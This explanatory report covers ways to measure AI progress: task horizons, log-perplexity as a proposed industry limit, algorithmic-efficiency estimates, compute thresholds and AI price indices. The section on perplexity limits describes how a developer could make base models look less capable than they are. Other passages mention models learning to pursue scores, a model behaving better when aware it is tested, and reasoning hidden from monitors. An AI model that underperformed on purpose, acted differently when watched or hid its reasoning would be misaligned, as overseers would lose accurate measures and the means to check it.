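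Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Outside that range, the curve was close to METR's straight line. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, and the step from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and o1 about 40, so much of the measured gain between them falls within this flat range. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures used.

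Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. They estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to those in METR's chart. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its hour figures are inaccurate.

They warn that the curve could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it is flat between one working week and four, a model could quadruple its horizon with only a slight improvement in ability.

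## Can prediction error on a fixed text replace a basket of tasks?

Developers can measure a language model by how well it predicts a text it has never seen, without giving it any tasks. If the text stays the same, the test is the same for models from different years.

Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems, write working code and act as an assistant. Prediction error describes the base model, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in the second stage.

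### How the score works

Before each token of the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. Lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose a model, given the first word, assigns 10% to "really", then 50% to "like" and 25% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.46. The perplexity is e^1.46, or about 4.3, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

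A fixed text is a fixed basket in which each of the *N* tokens is a small test with weight 1/*N*. These tests give partial credit. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% reduces the prediction error as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A weak model that would get zero on a hard benchmark still gets a usable score, and a strong model can improve on tokens it already guessed correctly. The fall in error from model A to model B plus the fall from B to C also always equals the fall from A to C, which chained price indices can't guarantee.

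The scale has no equivalent of 100%. The only limit is the unpredictability of the text itself, and nobody knows how large that is.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because the code is private, models are much less likely to have memorised it than a public benchmark.

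GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. On average (geometric mean over all tokens), GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%.

Pachocki links these levels to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the groundbreaking results began, with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki therefore proposes shared limits that developers would not cross until they reached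 a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

There are good reasons to expect prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, to outlast task benchmarks. OpenAI has tracked prediction error for years, while the tasks it wanted models to do changed almost completely. Better prediction has repeatedly come with abilities that nobody was testing for, which a task benchmark would miss. Developers can also calculate the score before reinforcement learning begins, which could give them an early warning.

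The record of prediction error across GPT models has gaps. OpenAI measured GPT-2 on older texts. Its curve for code starts only at GPT-3.5, and code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A fixed text can go out of date when developers change what they train models on.

The thresholds are also weaker evidence than they look. Pachocki identified them afterwards and acknowledges that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the measure useful, asks how much of the correlation exists simply because everything about AI models improves over time, which OpenAI's curve alone can't show.

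### Progress that prediction error misses

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's text. In between, reinforcement learning produced models that reason at length before answering. Even GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, scores about 25 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Someone who saw only the log-perplexity curve would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities but does not reduce its perplexity.

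Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own prediction errors. Kaplan compared both companies' results with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Prediction error | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
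| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
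| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rises by 22 points while prediction error barely changes. GPT-4.5 predicts the text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI, so a prediction-error limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that prediction error tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

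Over longer periods, prediction error falls as the AECI rises. Prediction error for Anthropic's models has fallen by more than a quarter since Claude 1, which scored 0.313 in March 2023. But the same drop in prediction error doesn't always come with the same rise in the AECI. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, prediction error fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. From the September internal model to the November one, prediction error fell by three times as much, but the AECI rose by 4.5 points.

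Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress prediction error misses among open-weight models. The data cover 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

ECI score = *a* + *b* × (log-perplexity of the base model) + *c* × (release date).

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 ECI points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in prediction.

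Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading closed models. It may also underestimate how much the measure misses, because all 19 models could already reason, so the data exclude the one-time gain from learning to reason, such as the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. Under a limit on perplexity, developers would probably also put more effort into the other sources of progress.

### Different texts and different tokens

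Anthropic and OpenAI each measure prediction error on their own text and in their own units, so, as Faisal notes, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The gap between Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts three times better.

Even on the same text, scores depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose that one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200. Two models give the whole passage the same probability, and in both cases the negative logarithms add up to 200. Their log-perplexities are 200/250 = 0.80 and 200/200 = 1.00, although neither predicts the passage better. Dividing by the length of the text instead removes the difference:

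bits per byte = 200 / (ln 2 × 1,000) ≈ 0.29 for both models.

This problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 2% fewer tokens for the same code, it would raise GPT-4o's log-perplexity by about 0.018. That is more than the visible difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a real improvement could be missing from the curve.

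Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison between companies is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer, and got a prediction error of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He called the access a special case and suggested using bits per byte and new shared texts for wider comparisons. A shared text would have to stay out of every company's training data, which gets harder as more companies hold a copy.

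### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced this shape. As Ivanov describes the objection, recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they would improve faster on code than on language in general. Ivanov checked this by measuring open models' perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the main result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because each of Ivanov's sets combined three sources, and scores on single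 sources sometimes agreed less well. OpenAI's text is closer to a single source, since it all comes from one company's code.

Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. With a small text, a difference like that between o1 (0.904) and o3 (0.902) could easily be chance. The fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since both models predicted the same text.

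The bend could also be a real improvement that is specific to pretraining. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation. gw (2026) similarly argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, which is further evidence that better prediction does not translate into capability at a fixed rate.

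### What an average over tokens leaves out

Log-perplexity gives every token the same weight, however much depends on it. In a program of 1,000 tokens, ten might determine whether it works. If a model raises its probability for those ten from 10% to 90%, it becomes far better at writing the program, and its log-perplexity falls by 0.022, about as much as OpenAI's score fell in a typical year before 2026. Another model could get the same improvement by raising its probability for the other 990 tokens from 60% to 61.3%, which would hardly change its ability to write the program.

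Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The argument for tracking it is that lower scores have come with new abilities, but this describes past models and could stop being true. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also point out that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate.

The size of an improvement is hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. Some tokens can't be predicted with certainty. If programmers call a variable `count` half the time and `total` the other half, no model can average a loss below ln 2, or 0.69, on that token. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 on OpenAI's whole text would remove 13% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.50, but 40% if it were 0.70. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even as small gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. *General capability and capabilities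 generally have no good y-axis* makes a related comparison with reaction time, which isn't a linear measure of human intelligence.

Log-perplexity has no visible ceiling like a benchmark's maximum score, but it can still flatten out. Testers can inspect the remaining failures on a benchmark to find out whether the questions are faulty, but nobody can tell directly how much of the remaining error on a text a better model could remove.

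### When the score becomes a limit

Kaplan calls prediction error an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a better guide to capability than training compute. Kaplan's further objections are to using it as a limit.

Under a limit on prediction error, developers would want their models to look less capable than they are, the reverse of their incentive on an ordinary benchmark. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument includes more practical methods. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of pretraining, or add other training goals alongside next-token prediction. The base model would then score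 worse, but the finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low prediction error, so the developer would lose almost nothing by scoring worse. By contrast, to lower its ECI score, it would have to sell a weaker product or misreport its results.

This is a strong objection to a limit on perplexity alone. It matters much less when a company is tracking its own research, because the company has no reason to spoil its own measurements.

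Kaplan also warns that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. The larger base models did better in automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores were Haiku 5.5 (3.19), Sonnet 5.5 (3.10), Opus 5.5 (2.79) and Fable 5.2 (2.67). But the comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

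Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves people and monitoring programs with less to check. This risk is central to OpenAI's case for a limit. Kaplan accepts it but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Kaplan would keep prediction error as an early warning and add the ECI or a similar measure of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

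## How does measured efficiency progress depend on the compute standard?

Researchers can also fix a level of performance and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. If a score took 10^24 operations to reach last year and takes 10^23 this year, compute efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for part of it. Even a saturated benchmark can supply the fixed level, because the compute needed to reach a score can keep falling long after every new model exceeds it. But the measured rate depends on which level the researcher fixes and which older method they use for comparison.

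### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet's pictures. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

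The factor of 44 depends partly on when AlexNet's developers stopped training it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If the developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30.

The choice of task made a larger difference. The compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image-recognition program, halved every 17 months. The halving time was six months for a translation benchmark and 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota figure comes from a single team improving its own system over two months.

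Hernandez and Brown point out that their measure starts only once some system has reached the chosen level, so it leaves out whatever made that level reachable. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing method to the standard of AlphaGo, the program that beat top Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Price statisticians have the same difficulty with new goods.

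The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected the prediction errors of about 230 models on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They fitted a formula in which error falls as models and datasets grow, and each parameter and token of data becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months).

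Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain. The data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that the extrapolation ignores the possibility that an innovation saves more compute at one scale than at another.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose that the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that better training could remove, is *C*^(−0.05) under an old method and *C*^(−0.06) under a new one. *C* is training compute, in units of the amount at which the two methods tie. If a developer spends *C* on the new method, the old method needs some larger amount *C*ₒ to reach the same loss:

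*C*ₒ^(−0.05) = *C*^(−0.06), so *C*ₒ = *C*^1.2.

The new method therefore saves a factor of *C*ₒ/*C* = *C*^0.2.

| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 10^5 | 10^6 | 10× |
| 10^10 | 10^12 | 100× |

Someone who tested both methods at *C* = 1 would find no advantage in the new one, and at lower values of *C* it is worse than the old one.

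The measured gain also depends on which method's compute budget is held fixed. Matching the new method's result at 10^10 would take 100 times as much compute with the old method. But matching the old method's result at 10^10 takes 10^8.33 with the new one, a reduction by a factor of only about 46. As with old and new weights in a price index, both comparisons are correct but measure different things. If the two loss curves had the same exponent, the factor would be the same at every scale and the choice wouldn't matter.

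Scale dependence can also make a single invention look like a series of inventions. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the saving in this example grows by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or 33%, each year, even if nobody improves the method again. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how a researcher who keeps comparing new models with the old method could mistake this growth for further inventions.

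### One large innovation or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this had happened with language models. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the earlier LSTM design, predicted a total saving of 21.7 times. They then compared the complete modern model directly with an LSTM and found a saving of 7.9 times, so multiplication had overstated the total almost threefold.

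They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with compute *C* as *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and *C*^(−0.093) for the modern Transformers. The modern Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Transformers with several older components had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of the modern Transformers, which suggests that the later improvements reduce compute by about the same factor at any scale.

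The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Under a 2020 rule named after Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, a tenfold larger budget goes to a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The efficiency lost by following the Kaplan rule rises with scale, at least for large models.

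Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a total saving of 3,360 times relative to an LSTM. Because the gains multiply, they calculated each one's share from its logarithm:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
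| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

At 10^16 operations, the total saving could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

These results fit poorly with the earlier estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got that figure from a formula in which the Transformer lowers reducible loss by a fixed percentage and the exponents stay the same. Any saving that grew with compute would show up in their yearly trend instead. Newer models in their data also tended to use more compute, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Versions of their formula with changing exponents fitted nearly as well as the one they chose.

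The experiments are a more direct test, but their largest runs used only about 10^17 operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from one set of small experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers. The finding that the saving grows with scale is therefore much better supported than the factor of 352.

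The measured efficiency gain also depends heavily on whether the compute budget is fixed for the older or the newer architecture. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need roughly 3,600 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a Transformer could match it with about 370 times less compute.

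Changing the reference method can reduce measured progress to zero. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

### Comparing the estimates

Converted to a common unit, the main estimates are:

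| Source | Performance held fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 operations | prediction error | 2012–2023 | about 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at growing compute | prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
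| Ho and colleagues (Rosetta Stone scale) | estimated capability | to 2025 | 6× |
| Scher, median | index score | 2023–2025 | 16× |
| Scher, weighted average | index score | 2023–2025 | 57× |

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a second study of image recognition, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5x per year. Its confidence interval runs from less than four months to more than 25, so it doesn't contradict Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

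Gundlach and colleagues say their total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. However, their total covers the 11 years from 2012, while the earlier one covers only the nine from 2014. Over 11 years, rates of 2.1 and 2.8 times a year would produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 20. The team's experiments therefore leave more of the earlier estimate unexplained than the comparison of totals suggests.

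The estimate of sixfold progress a year uses the capability scale that combines old and new tests. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises by a constant amount, *k*, for each unit of log compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first generation gave a rate of about fivefold a year, the second about fourfold, and the third about 20-fold. Because the formula keeps *k* constant, it rules out the kind of scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found.

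The highest figure comes from an online forum post, Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability level already reached. For each of 13 thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any model had before. Where there were at least two such models, Scher fitted a line through their compute over time. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57× per year.

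Scher's estimates of 16 and 57 times a year differ only because the first is the median across thresholds and the second is a weighted average. At a score of 45, the fitted rate was 30,000 times a year. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Dropping that threshold lowers the weighted average to about 25. After a commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were largely responsible for the results, Scher re-ran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median is the better summary, and Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

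Some of the remaining spread comes from the choice of reference point. Changing the scale alone changes Gundlach and colleagues' figures, and Scher's rates at most thresholds between 15 and 40 range from about 9 to 26 times a year. But the estimates also measure different kinds of progress. The prediction-error studies cover only pretraining, whereas Scher's scores also reflect reinforcement learning and lengthy reasoning before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models' improvement on some benchmarks was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. If that one-time gain fell within a two-year window, it would multiply each year's rate by √10, or about 3.2. A pretraining rate of 2.8 would become about 9, roughly two-thirds of the way to Scher's median on a log scale.

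When a developer distills a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs, the measured saving depends on whether the compute standard includes the stronger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving if the larger model already exists, but a developer who has to train both uses 103% of the original compute and saves nothing. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up to the frontier much more than it helps them advance it.

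The index may favour newer models. Scher notes that it relied heavily on recent tests and on tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier. A 2023 model would need an enormous amount of compute to make up for that, so the measured saving is larger than it would be on an older basket.

Scher also made a forecast that became harder to check when the basket changed. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 operations scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. By then Artificial Analysis had replaced that version of the index, and the highest score on the new one was 53. Checking the prediction would require running the old tests again.

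*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that imply halving times of six to eight months: the estimate from prediction error, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on falling prices for using open models. They hold different things constant, so their similarity is weak evidence that any of them is right. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency progress across all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

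### Compute as a legal threshold

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such thresholds as of April 2025. The EU's AI Act used 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 to define "controlled models". Compute has a practical advantage over a benchmark score because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

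As developers buy more computers, more of their models cross a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise such thresholds over time. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^26 operations can do after three years what used to take 2.7 × 10^27. A regulator should therefore raise the threshold to cover only the largest models, or lower it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

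The 10^26 threshold already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan said that many of them took far less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Compute can also rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4.5 on the Rosetta Stone scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred prediction error to compute as a basis for pacing AI development because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

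These examples are a serious problem for a rule that treats compute as a measure of danger. They matter less for the narrower use recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), where crossing the threshold triggers notification and further tests, which inform what precautions the developer must take. But even as a first filter, a threshold only works if the models of concern exceed it, so the paper advises regulators to update their thresholds and add other measures.

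### A compute limit adjusted by a basket

A commenter on an online forum proposed a way to keep a compute limit up to date. Regulators would measure algorithmic progress with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists measure inflation, and would revise the basket as people's uses of AI changed. They would limit training compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit, as some employers adjust wages for inflation. In its simplest form,

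new limit = old limit / measured gain in efficiency.

Starting from 10^26 operations, the limit would depend enormously on whose estimate the regulator adopted:

| Measured gain per year | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the highest limit is 400 times the lowest. By comparison, the Boskin Commission found a bias of 1.1 percentage points a year in the US consumer price index, which would distort an inflation-adjusted wage by about 2% over the same period.

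To keep developers at the capability that the original limit allowed, the regulator would also need to know how much less compute the new methods use to reach that capability. In the earlier example, with an old limit of 10^10, they use 46 times less. If the regulator instead applied the 100-fold reduction measured on the newest models, the new limit would be about half as high as intended. With the fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers, the same mistake would make the limit about ten times too low.

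The commenter also recognised that developers would have a reason to move into fields the basket didn't cover. To address this, the commenter suggested testing large general models on each new field, using their scores as the field's starting level, and letting the permitted level grow by the same percentage as the rest of the basket. New kinds of specialised model could not exceed that level. But the same percentage would allow much larger gains in some fields than in others. If permitted scores grew by 10% a year, a field that started at 50% could rise by five points in the first year, while one that started at 2% could rise by only 0.2 points.

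## How does the measure of quality change the measured fall in AI prices?

Economists also hold AI performance fixed to measure how quickly it gets cheaper. Their estimates range from a fall of 7% a year to a 900-fold fall. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies hold constant, which may be a particular model, a score on one test or a level on a capability scale.

### Matched models and hedonic regression

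Suppose a company sells a small model, A, and a large one, B, and never changes their prices. In June it launches better versions, C and D, at the same prices, and at the end of the month it withdraws A and B.

| Model | On sale | Price per million tokens | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to June | $1 | 1 |
| B | January to June | $4 | 3 |
| C | from June | $1 | 2 |
| D | from June | $4 | 4 |

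A matched-model index compares each model only with its own earlier price. A and B cost the same in June as in January, and C and D cost the same in July as in June, so the index records no change even though buyers now get more for their money.

A hedonic index can capture this improvement. Its regression assumes that, apart from random error,

log price = α + β × capability + month effect.

The coefficient β shows how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model in the same month. The month effect shows how the price of a given capability changes over time. In both January and July, two extra points of capability go with a fourfold price, so β is ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. The averages then give

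change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

= 0 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.69.

Since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, the price of a given capability has halved. A capability of 3 cost $4 in January, and July's prices imply it would now cost $2.

A matched-model index can still work well if old products get cheaper when better ones arrive, because those price cuts reflect the improvement. For a long time this was roughly true of microprocessors. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) found that their hedonic index tracked the official US producer price index closely until 2004. Over the 2000s, Intel's posted price for a given chip began to change much less over the chip's life, which they argue made the matched-model method misleading. From 2008 to 2013, their hedonic index fell 43% a year, while the official index fell 8%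 a year. At those rates, performance that cost $100 at the start would cost $6 after five years according to the hedonic index and $66 according to the official one.

### A hedonic index for AI

Economists who built hedonic indices for computers measured quality by features such as clock speed and memory. An AI model has no comparable list of specifications, so Zhu used an item response model to estimate each model's capability from its benchmark scores. The data include 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, and 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The prices cover text and code models sold through APIs, and most come from archived web pages. In total, 500 models have both a price and a capability estimate.

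Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors that link older models to newer ones. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released on each side of 1 July 2024 and still had to separate the newer models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few results from distorting the scale, but a fault in an anchor affects every model.

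When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest data and 1.9 times as much in the latest. A single β for the whole period would have hidden this change, so Zhu ran a separate regression for each 13-month window and spliced the last monthly change from each window onto the index.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in log units, or about 7%. Zhu's main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89, or 10% to 59%). The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their improved capability, valued at β, lowered the hedonic index by 0.58 a year, so that index's whole decline came from better models.

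The decline was also uneven. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of September's fall. In the three months with the largest changes, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Starting the series one month later, after the February drop, lowers the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43. The figure of 40% a year therefore reflects a few product launches and is a poor basis for a forecast.

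An earlier version of the paper used data through August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. Only the August prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the two sources listed different sets of models. The index fell sharply that month, although the median price change among the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. Zhu concluded that the change of source caused the fall and ended the series in July.

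### Why the ranking can survive when the distances do not

The capability estimates contain errors, and Zhu tried three ways of handling them. One treats every estimate as exact. The main method, called plausible values, repeats the calculation with 20 random draws from each model's likely range of capability. These draws don't account for prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and makes the index fall more slowly. The third method, regression calibration, moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that first appeared in the price data in the same month. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

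The choice of anchors mattered as much as the choice of method. If newer models saw a test's answers during training, they would score higher on it than their results on other tests predict. Zhu's primary check compared models released before and after each anchor's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than almost every model in the data, so the comparison wasn't possible for them. A secondary check grouped models by year of release and allowed for the bunching of scores near a test's maximum. Of the nine anchors it covered, six behaved differently for models from different years: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and a school science test called ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI).

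Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between model generations, such as newer models' ability to reason at length before answering.

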